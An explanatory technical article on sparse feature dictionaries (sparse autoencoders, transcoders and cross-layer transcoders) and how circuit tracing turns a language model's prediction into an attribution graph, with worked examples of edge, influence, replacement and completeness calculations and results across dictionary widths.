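# Wide sparse feature dictionaries and circuit tracing in large language models

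## Feature dictionaries and why they are made wide

A sparse feature dictionary is a trained list of directions that researchers use to express a language model's internal activity as a short sum of those directions. Each entry, called a feature, has an encoder direction that detects a pattern in the activity and one or more decoder directions that it adds to the sum when the pattern is present. Current dictionaries hold from sixteen thousand to tens of millions of features, but only tens or hundreds are active on any one word.

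Circuit tracing uses such a dictionary to explain single predictions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an 18-layer research model at Anthropic that completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Anthropic's researchers can inspect every weight behind that answer, but a list of weights doesn't explain it. They want to know which part of the computation responded to the name, which part registered that a sport had to follow, and how the two combined. To identify these steps, they need units that each do one recognizable job.

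### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (4,096 numbers long in the open model Qwen3-8B, for instance). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}};\ \text{positions up to this one})$$

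$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The running vector $x$ is the residual stream. Attention heads, the terms under the sum, carry information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. In its basic form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers in the longer list are the neurons. Attention and MLP layers only add to the residual stream, so what one layer adds remains available to every later layer unless a later layer cancels it.

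### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

In some networks, a few neurons are natural units for an explanation, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, in which short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that neurons' strongest activations were about as coherent as those of learned features.

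The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. On this view, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. These directions are almost at right angles to each other, so when one concept is present, a readout along any overlapping direction picks up a little of it too. This interference stays low if most concepts are absent most of the time, because two overlapping concepts are then rarely present together.

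Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress synthetic concepts into fewer numbers and then recover them through a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. When a network had to compress five concepts into two numbers and most of the concepts were usually present, it represented the two most important ones as directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was usually absent, the network also stored some of the others, using directions that overlapped. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how far these results carry over to real networks.

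The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case of superposition, a model that stores two concepts in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each concept is present independently with probability $p$. A positive $h$ means the first concept is present, and a negative $h$ means the second is. This nonlinear readout fails only when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. It recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each concept's variance, or 99% at $p = 0.01$. A linear readout recovers at most half of the variance, however rare the concepts are.

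A space with more dimensions can hold far more directions with little overlap. Shi and colleagues review a bound showing that, for $d$ unit-length directions in $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap between pairs is at least $(d-m)/(m(d-1))$. Some arrangements reach this bound, so a million directions in 4,096 dimensions can have a root-mean-square overlap of only about 0.016, where 1 would mean that two directions coincide.

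Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concepts lie at exact right angles and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts although the concepts do not overlap. But if the superposition hypothesis holds, the units to look for are directions, and there are more of them than the space has dimensions. Standard decompositions such as principal component analysis return at most one direction per dimension, so they cannot recover them all. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. A dictionary built on that ordering needs many entries, with few of them active at once.

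### The sparse autoencoder

The simplest such dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It reads an activation $x$ at one place in the model, for example the residual stream after layer 12, and predicts that same $x$ from a few active features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write it as an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

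Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of one feature. The product of that row with $x$ measures how strongly the pattern is present, and the activation function $\sigma$ decides whether the feature becomes active. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a decoder direction, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the decoder directions of the active features, each scaled by its activation, plus a constant offset. Training minimizes a reconstruction loss and, in most designs, a sparsity penalty:

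$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

Without a sparsity penalty, nothing in training would keep most features in the wide middle layer inactive. The penalty's coefficient, $\lambda$, sets how much reconstruction accuracy is traded for sparsity.

The designs differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a ReLU and penalized the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). Because this penalty falls whenever an activation gets smaller, even if the same features stay active, training pushes every activation below the value that would reconstruct best. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and zeroes the rest, so the researcher chooses the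 number of active features directly. McDougall and colleagues use JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold $\theta_i$, zeroes values below it and leaves values above it unchanged. Their penalty depends on the number of active features, which does not change when a threshold shifts very slightly, so the penalty provides no gradient and training has to use an approximate one.

A small example shows what the activation function is for. Take a two-dimensional activation and a dictionary of four features with decoder directions

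$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = (0,\,1), \quad d_3 = (0.6,\,0.8), \quad d_4 = (-0.8,\,0.6)$$

Let each encoder direction equal the decoder direction, and set the biases to zero. For the input $x = (1, 2)$ the four encoder products are 1, 2, 2.2 and 0.4. All are positive, so a plain ReLU leaves all four features active, and the reconstruction comes out as $(2, 4)$, twice the input, because the overlapping directions count the same content twice. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps only feature 3, at 2.2. The reconstruction is then

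$$\hat{x} = 2.2 \times (0.6,\,0.8) = (1.32,\,1.76)$$

The squared error is $0.32^2 + 0.24^2 = 0.16$, against a squared length of 5 for the input, so one number and one direction account for all but 3.2% of it. JumpReLU with a threshold of 2.1 on every feature gives the same result. A ReLU can also turn off the other three features, for example with an encoder bias of $-2$, but this lowers feature 3's activation to 0.2 and shrinks the reconstruction to $(0.12, 0.16)$. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this problem because they can turn off weak features without reducing the activations of the rest.

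### Transcoders

An SAE describes what the model represents at one point, but not how an MLP layer transforms it. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Suppose a researcher has one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, and finds that the surname feature caused a particular later feature to fire on some sentence. The researcher still wouldn't know whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without the later one. The path between the two features runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the strength of the connection changes with the input, so the researcher can infer little about other sentences from this one.

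A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input without using the layer's neurons.

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$L = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

Dunefsky and colleagues used a ReLU and an L1 penalty here too. A feature's encoder direction is now in the space of MLP inputs and its decoder direction is in the space of MLP outputs, so the two need not resemble each other. In the example above, suppose the MLP layer turns $(1, 2)$ into $(-2, 0.5)$. Feature 3 could keep its encoder direction and take the decoder direction $(-0.9, 0.2)$, and its activation of 2.2 would then yield $(-1.98, 0.44)$. The feature now acts as a small rule that writes one pattern when it detects another. Chaining such rules from layer to layer makes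 it possible to draw an attribution graph, the map of one prediction that circuit tracing produces.

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) are transcoders trained independently, one for each layer. McDougall and colleagues also trained skip transcoders, a variant with a direct linear path from input to output alongside the features.

The residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, so if each layer has its own dictionary, several dictionaries may learn the same concept. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case in which the model combines two concepts into a third over a few layers. Separate SAEs would describe this with 13 features connected by many arrows, most of which only show that a concept is still present, when three features would be enough. A model may also build one concept in several layers at once, in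 which case no single-layer dictionary would capture all of it.

Their remedy was a family of dictionaries that span layers. The member that matters for circuit tracing is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and of all later ones. In the version of Ameisen and colleagues, with $x^\ell$ for the residual stream and $y^\ell$ for the MLP output at layer $\ell$:

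$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A feature that reads at layer 3 of a model with 18 MLP layers thus has 16 decoder directions, one for each layer from 3 to 18, and they may all differ. Training fits every layer together:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

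The tanh function rises steeply from zero and levels off at one. A strongly active feature therefore adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty behaves roughly like a count of active features. The term $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of all the feature's decoder directions joined into one vector. Including it prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder directions to match. The reduction in features carries a risk that Lindsey and colleagues noted at the outset. A feature that jumps straight from layer 3 to layer 18 probably shows a different causal path from the one in the model, where the layers in between may have passed the signal along.

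### Width, L0, unexplained variance and dead features

Dictionary width is the number of features. For SAEs and per-layer transcoders, papers usually report the width per layer, so a width of 100,000 in an 18-layer model means 1.8 million features in all. For a CLT, Ameisen and colleagues report the total over all layers. Researchers choose the width before training, and Shi and colleagues warn against reading it as a count of what the model represents. Many features in a wide dictionary probably overlap, so a dictionary of 30 million features does not show that the model represents 30 million concepts.

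L0 is the average number of features active per token. It too can refer to one layer or to the whole model.

Unexplained variance (FVU) measures what the reconstruction misses. It divides the squared error of the dictionary by the squared error of a constant guess, the mean activation $\bar{y}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar{y}\|^2}$$

A score of zero means a perfect reconstruction, and one means the reconstruction is no better than the constant guess. For an SAE, $x$ takes the place of $y$. The measure treats all variance alike, whether or not the model uses it, so researchers also put the reconstruction back into the model and test how well the model still predicts text. How good the result looks depends heavily on the comparison. When Gao and colleagues ran this test with a 16-million-feature SAE on one layer of GPT-4, the dictionary recovered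 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing the layer's activations. They preferred a harsher comparison, in which the altered model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Dead features never, or almost never, activate. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens. Dead features take up memory and contribute nothing, and they tend to stay dead because a feature that does not activate gets little or no training signal. In wide dictionaries they can be the majority. Up to 90% of features died in the runs where Gao and colleagues took no countermeasures, and only about 12 million of the 34 million features in an Anthropic dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were alive. Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features by starting training with each encoder direction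 equal to its decoder direction and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

A dictionary can have both a low L0 and a low FVU and still be useless. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token. It could hold a separate feature for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly, but it would explain nothing, since no two situations would share a feature. A wider dictionary has room to represent rarer concepts but also to break common ones into pieces, and measurements are needed to tell which happens at realistic widths.

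### From small models to production models

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, small open models whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. In their main comparison, the dictionary was only twice as wide as the activation it described. Its features still scored better on an automated interpretability test than the model's own dimensions or the directions from principal component analysis, although the advantage nearly disappeared in the last layer.

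The following year, Gao and colleagues trained their dictionary for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens, and Anthropic built the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, both production models. Others had proposed transcoders without pursuing them. Dunefsky and colleagues tried them on smaller models, with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found that they did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, fidelity and interpretability. Lindsey and colleagues reported the first experiments with cross-layer transcoders in October 2024. By March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had trained them on the 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model, and used them to trace circuits.

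Researchers outside these companies mostly depend on open suites. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December, with SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for seven Qwen models, at 16 to 64 times the width of the residual stream.

| Dictionary | Width | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues: transcoders, Gemma 3 | 16,000 to 256,000 per layer | 10 to 150 per layer |
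| McDougall and colleagues: residual-stream SAEs, Gemma 3 | 16,000 to 1 million per layer | 10 to 150 per layer |
| *Qwen-Scope*: residual-stream SAEs, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 32,000 to 128,000 per layer | 50 or 100 per layer |
| Ameisen and colleagues: CLT, 18-layer model | 300,000 to 10 million over all layers | 88 in total at the largest width |
| Ameisen and colleagues: CLT, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 300,000 to 30 million over all layers | 235 in total at the largest width |

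At their largest widths, the two CLTs failed to reconstruct about 11.5% of the MLP outputs in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a normalized measure averaged over layers. Even with 30 million features, the Haiku CLT left an error that any account of the model's predictions has to include.

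## How a dictionary turns one prediction into a graph of features

Many of the features active on a prompt have little effect on the model's answer, so to trace a circuit, a researcher has to find out how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The direct method is to switch off one feature at a time and rerun the model, but with hundreds of active features per token, this takes thousands of runs for a single sentence. Gradients give all the contributions much faster. The results are approximate for SAE features but can be exact for transcoder features, although only for an altered copy of the model.

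### Why SAE features give approximate effects

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built graphs of SAE features for Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, each with 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. They then rewrote each activation $x$ as the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ plus an error term $\epsilon$. This leaves the model's computation unchanged but makes every feature activation and error term a variable in it.

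A feature's importance is its indirect effect on some measure $m$ of the output, such as the difference in log probability between "are" and "is". If the feature has activation $a$ on the prompt "The teacher" and $a'$ on "The teachers", the effect is the change in $m$ when the researcher runs the first prompt with the feature set to $a'$. With only one prompt, $a'$ is zero. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in activation by a gradient:

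$$\text{IE} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a)$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at once. The estimate assumes that the model's output changes linearly between $a$ and $a'$, but an MLP's neurons are nonlinear. Suppose a feature with activation $z$ feeds a neuron that outputs $\text{ReLU}(2z - 3)$. At $z = 2$ the neuron outputs 1 and the slope is 2. Removing the feature lowers the output by only 1, to 0, but the gradient estimate is a drop of $2 \times 2 = 4$.

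Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients, a slower method that averages the slope at ten points between the two activations. In the example, the slope is 2 at two of the ten points and 0 at the rest, so the predicted drop is 0.8, close to the true drop of 1.

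Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject–verb agreement, for example whether "The athlete that the managers like" continues with "do" or "does". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison is biased toward the features, because some of those nodes were error terms, which are whole vectors and can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error terms of the residual stream sharply reduced performance.

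For SAE features on either side of an MLP layer, Dunefsky and colleagues write the contribution of the earlier feature $z$ to the later feature $z'$ as

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

where $y$ is the activation of the MLP layer. The last factor makes the strength of the connection change with the input. Between two transcoder features at the same token, the contribution is simpler:

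$$z\,(d \cdot e')$$

Here $d$ is the decoder direction of the earlier feature and $e'$ is the encoder direction of the later one. Only the activation $z$ depends on the prompt. The nonlinear step now happens inside each feature, between its encoder and its decoder, so no MLP nonlinearity lies between one feature's decoder and the next feature's encoder. If a signal passes through an MLP layer between two features, it appears in the graph as a path through one of that layer's features.

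Marks and colleagues compute gradients through the model's real MLP layers, whereas the transcoder product runs through an imitation of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in the open-source library *circuit-tracer*, describe gradient estimates for SAE circuits as fast but lower in quality, and transcoder edges as exact. But the edges are exact for a model in which the dictionary replaces the MLP layers. How well they describe the original model depends on how well the dictionary imitates those layers.

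### The local replacement model

The simplest such model is the replacement model, which uses the dictionary's reconstructions in place of the MLP outputs and leaves everything else alone. It is a weak substitute for the original. Each layer's reconstruction error alters the input of the next layer, and the errors compound, so that even the largest CLT of Ameisen and colleagues for their 18-layer model reproduced the most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. Attention and normalization also remain nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the same construction for per-layer transcoders:

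1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization denominators and the output $y$ of every MLP layer at every token.
2. Put the dictionary in place of the MLP layers.
3. Hold the attention patterns at their recorded values. An attention head's output at token $t$ is $\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s} W_{OV}\, x_s$, where $\alpha_{t,s}$ is the attention paid to token $s$ and $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix. The weights $\alpha$ normally come from a nonlinear function of the residual stream. Once they are constants, the head only multiplies by matrices and adds.
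4. Hold the normalization denominators at their recorded values. The model normally divides the residual stream by a measure of its own size before each attention and MLP layer, and with a constant denominator this step is linear too.
5. At every layer and token, add the constant vector $y - \hat{y}$, the part of the MLP output that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

The result matches the original model exactly on this prompt. Both models start from the same token embeddings, and the recorded attention patterns and denominators are the ones the original computed, so the first attention layer gives the same output in both. The dictionary receives the same vector as the original MLP layer and produces $\hat{y}$. Adding $y - \hat{y}$ restores $y$, so the second layer starts from an identical residual stream. The same reasoning applies to every layer up to the output.

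The match would be perfect even with a poor dictionary, so it is not evidence that the features are the right ones. If no feature were active, for example, the error vectors would equal the MLP outputs.

A dictionary can reproduce an MLP layer's output with no error and still compute it differently. For example, an MLP layer might detect whether two signals are both present by computing $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, while a dictionary feature uses only the first signal and computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$. When both signals equal 1, both outputs are 1 and the error is zero. If a researcher removes the second signal, the MLP layer's output drops to 0 while the feature stays at 1. Training would not correct this mismatch if the two signals always occurred together in the training text. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function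 at one point and can diverge away from it. They use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how closely the replacement model's mechanisms match the original model's. Estimating it requires perturbing both models and comparing their responses.

### Nodes and edges

The local replacement model is a large network in which the features act as neurons. Its attribution graph has four types of node.

| Node | Number in the graph | What it adds to the residual stream | Incoming edges |
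|---|---|---|---|
| Token | One per token of the prompt | The token's embedding | No |
| Feature | One per active feature at each token position | Its activation times its decoder directions | Yes |
| Error | One per layer and token position | The unreconstructed part of the MLP output | No |
| Output | One per candidate next token | Nothing | Yes |

An output node stands for a logit, the score the model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. Hanna and colleagues trace back from the ten most likely tokens, or from fewer if a smaller set already covers 95% of the probability.

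The edges follow from the linearity of the frozen model. A feature $t$ multiplies its encoder direction with the residual stream at its own layer and token, which gives a number $h_t$, its input before the threshold. That residual stream is a sum of everything that earlier nodes wrote, after attention heads and normalization have passed it along. The number $h_t$ therefore splits into one term per earlier node, and each term is an edge. For a source feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ in a CLT, Ameisen and colleagues write the edge as

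$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

The sum runs over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads. The frozen Jacobian $J$ adds up every linear route from where the source writes to where the target reads, with the frozen normalization included. At each step of a route, the signal either stays unchanged in the residual stream or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's matrix $W_{OV}$ and the recorded attention weight. A feature in a per-layer transcoder writes to only one layer, so the sum has a single term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this version, decoder times frozen Jacobian times encoder, for Gemma 3 4B, which takes images as well as text as input.

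Feature 3 in the earlier transcoder example had an activation of 2.2 and the decoder direction $(-0.9, 0.2)$. Suppose a later feature at the same token has the encoder direction $(-1, 1)$. Leaving normalization aside, the edge through the residual stream is

$$2.2 \times (0.9 + 0.2) = 2.42$$

If the later feature is at the next token instead, and one attention head copies the vector unchanged with an attention weight of 0.5, the edge is 1.21. The factor of 1.1 for the direct route depends only on the two directions, so it is the same on every prompt. Researchers call this factor a virtual weight and also study it across prompts.

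For error and token nodes the formula is the same, with the error vector or the embedding in place of activation times decoder. Because every contribution has an edge, the incoming edges add up to the target's input, apart from a constant if the dictionary has bias terms:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

The threshold is applied after this sum, so the size of an edge doesn't always predict the effect of removing it. Suppose the later feature has a threshold of 2 and receives 2.42 from feature 3, 0.2 from another feature and $-0.5$ from an error node. Its input is 2.12, so it is active. The edge of 0.2 is less than a tenth of the total, but without it the input would be 1.92 and the feature would switch off.

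The program computes the edges backward. It starts with one target's encoder direction, sends it back through the frozen model, stopping at every MLP output, and multiplies the result by each earlier node's output. One backward pass gives all incoming edges of one target, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which traces only the 7,500 most influential features, computing a graph takes seconds for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

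The graph is missing two kinds of information. The first is why an attention head attended to a particular token. An edge can show that the head carried information from that token to another, but the graph treats attention patterns as constants, so it doesn't explain them. For some predictions, forming the attention pattern is the main step.

The second is whatever influences the error nodes. In the original model, the part of an MLP output that the dictionary misses also depends on earlier features, but the construction treats it as a constant, so the trace stops there. Ameisen and colleagues found an extreme case when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal features' input.

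### Influence along indirect paths

A complete graph is too large to read. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a CLT, trained for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B, that activates 360 features per token over all layers. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore yields about 7,200 feature nodes and 720 error nodes, with millions of edges between them. Researchers want to keep the nodes that matter to the output. Direct edges to the output don't reliably identify these nodes, because an early feature may act entirely through later ones.

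Ameisen and colleagues measure influence over paths of any length. They first take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for its target, so that the incoming edges of each node sum to one:

$$\hat{A}_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}$$

An entry of $\hat{A}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from node $s$. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the shares that arrive in two steps, a third factor gives three steps, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all:

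$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

The sum is finite because edges only run forward through the layers, so the model's depth limits the length of any path. If there are several output nodes, a node's influence is its average influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

Taking absolute values discards the difference between support and suppression. If a feature receives $+5$ from one feature, $-4$ from another and $+1$ from an error node, the error node supplies half of the net input of 2, but its normalized share is a tenth. When large edges cancel, any measure computed from $B$ can make an error node look less important than it is.

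### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features and how much through errors. Zhuo and colleagues give exact definitions, following Ameisen and colleagues. Every path that ends at the output $o$ begins at either a token or an error node, because these are the only nodes without inputs. The influence of all tokens and errors on the output thus adds up to one, and the replacement score is the tokens' part:

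$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{\text{tokens } e} B_{o,e}$$

It is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output through features alone. The completeness score starts from each node separately. Let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s input that comes from tokens and features, with errors making up the rest. The score is the average of $f_v$ over the features and the output, weighted by influence on the output:

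$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{o,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{o,v}}$$

In this formula the output itself has a weight of one.

A graph with three features is small enough to work out by hand. The output gets 0.6 of its input from feature Q, 0.2 from feature R and 0.2 from an error node. Q gets 0.7 from feature P and 0.3 from an error node. R gets 0.5 from a token and 0.5 from an error node. P gets all of its input from a token.

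Only two routes lead from the prompt to the output. The route through P and Q carries $1 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$, and the route through R carries $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$. The replacement score is their sum, 0.52. Errors supply the remaining 0.48, of which 0.20 arrives directly, 0.18 through Q and 0.10 through R.

For the completeness score, each node counts according to its influence:

| Node | Influence on the output | Share of input not from errors | Product |
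|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| P | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Total | 2.22 | | 1.74 |

The completeness score is $1.74 / 2.22$, or about 0.78. It is higher than the replacement score of 0.52 because it averages shares, while the replacement score multiplies them along a path from the prompt. Errors supply 30% of feature Q's input and another 20% of the output's input directly. These losses accumulate in the replacement score, but the completeness score counts each one once, at the node where it occurs.

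The gap between the completeness and replacement scores widens as paths get longer. In a chain of eight nodes where each gets 90% of its input from the previous step and 10% from an error, completeness is 0.90 but the replacement score is $0.9^8$, or 0.43. A dictionary that produces shorter paths can therefore raise the replacement score without reconstructing any layer better, which matters when comparing CLTs with per-layer transcoders. On one prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, completeness was 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the per-layer transcoders, while the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

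Both scores count a feature as an explanation even if nobody can tell what it responds to, so the small graph would score the same if nobody could interpret P. The scores also describe the local replacement model, so a graph can score well even if the original model reaches its answer by other steps.

### Pruning

To make the graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by its normalized weight times the influence of its target, and keep the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the number of edges to a five-hundredth, while losing about 20% of the explained behavior. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary and set them by hand.

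A pruned node counts as an error in the scores. If pruning removes R from the small graph, the replacement score drops from 0.52 to 0.42 and completeness from 0.78 to 0.71. For a real prompt that ends in an unfinished acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report the following trade-off:

| Node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
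| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Other pruning rules are possible. Dunefsky and colleagues worked backward from one feature and kept only the strongest contributors at each step, which can discard a node that contributes a little to many others. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* drops every edge below a fixed size. This rule is simple, but an edge below the cutoff can still supply most of the input to a weakly active feature.

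Graphs pruned by influence often still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then inspect the features one by one and select a smaller part of the graph to present as the circuit.

### What a wider dictionary changes in the graph

A wider dictionary usually leaves smaller errors, which weakens the edges from error nodes. Each of these edges is the node's error vector multiplied by the frozen Jacobian and the target's encoder direction, so halving the vector halves all of the node's edges. The original model fixes the residual stream that the target reads, so features and tokens must supply whatever the errors no longer do. If every error share in the small graph fell by half and the other inputs grew in proportion, the replacement score would rise from 0.52 to 0.74 and completeness from 0.78 to 0.90.

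A lower FVU does not guarantee such a gain. FVU measures the error in all directions of the MLP output, while an edge depends only on the part of the error that reaches the target's encoder direction. Added features could reduce the error mostly in directions that do not affect any influential node, which would hardly change the scores. Researchers therefore have to measure the scores on actual graphs at each width.

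A wider dictionary can also have several features that play the same role. Suppose it splits Q into three narrower features that are all active on this prompt, and each gets 70% of its input from P and gives 0.2 to the output. The replacement score is still 0.52 and completeness is still 0.78, but the graph is harder to read. Q used to be the most influential feature, and each of its parts now has no more influence than R. A pruning threshold that would have removed R and kept Q may now remove some of the parts as well, and an experiment that switches off only one part will show about a third of the effect of switching off Q.

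Splitting doesn't necessarily make the graph larger, because the number of feature nodes depends on L0 and the length of the prompt, and a TopK dictionary activates the same number of features per token at any width. But when the number of features is fixed, using three features for one role takes up two extra places that could have gone to features that reduce errors elsewhere.

Ameisen and colleagues found such overlap in the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features active on "Digital" each respond to that word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers therefore merged them into a supernode, a group they treat as one node. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering decoder directions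 or the graph's edges, but no method covered all the groupings they needed, so they group features by hand. The right groups depend on the prompt, because features that play the same role in an acronym may play different roles elsewhere.

Ameisen and colleagues do not score their published supernode diagrams because these often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate that a prompt is a math problem. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and graphs, computes both scores for hand-grouped graphs. Under the definitions in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), only the features a user has grouped count as explained. In the small graph, grouping P and Q but leaving out R would give a replacement score of 0.42 on Neuronpedia, compared with 0.52 for the full graph, even with the same dictionary and prompt.

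## Training runs at different widths

To measure the benefit of extra features, researchers train dictionaries of several widths on the same model and compare them. Ameisen and colleagues trained two series of CLTs, with total features ranging from 300,000 to 10 million for their 18-layer model and from 300,000 to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Cross-layer transcoders in two Anthropic models

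Reconstruction error fell as width increased in both series, to 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Haiku. L0 stayed roughly constant in the 18-layer model but fell in Haiku.

The replacement model also matched the original model's next-token prediction more often as width grew, reaching 50% for the largest CLT on the 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues drew the prompts for this test at random from a public collection of pretraining text and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out "boring" ones. Agreement would probably be higher on unfiltered text, which contains many tokens that are easy to predict.

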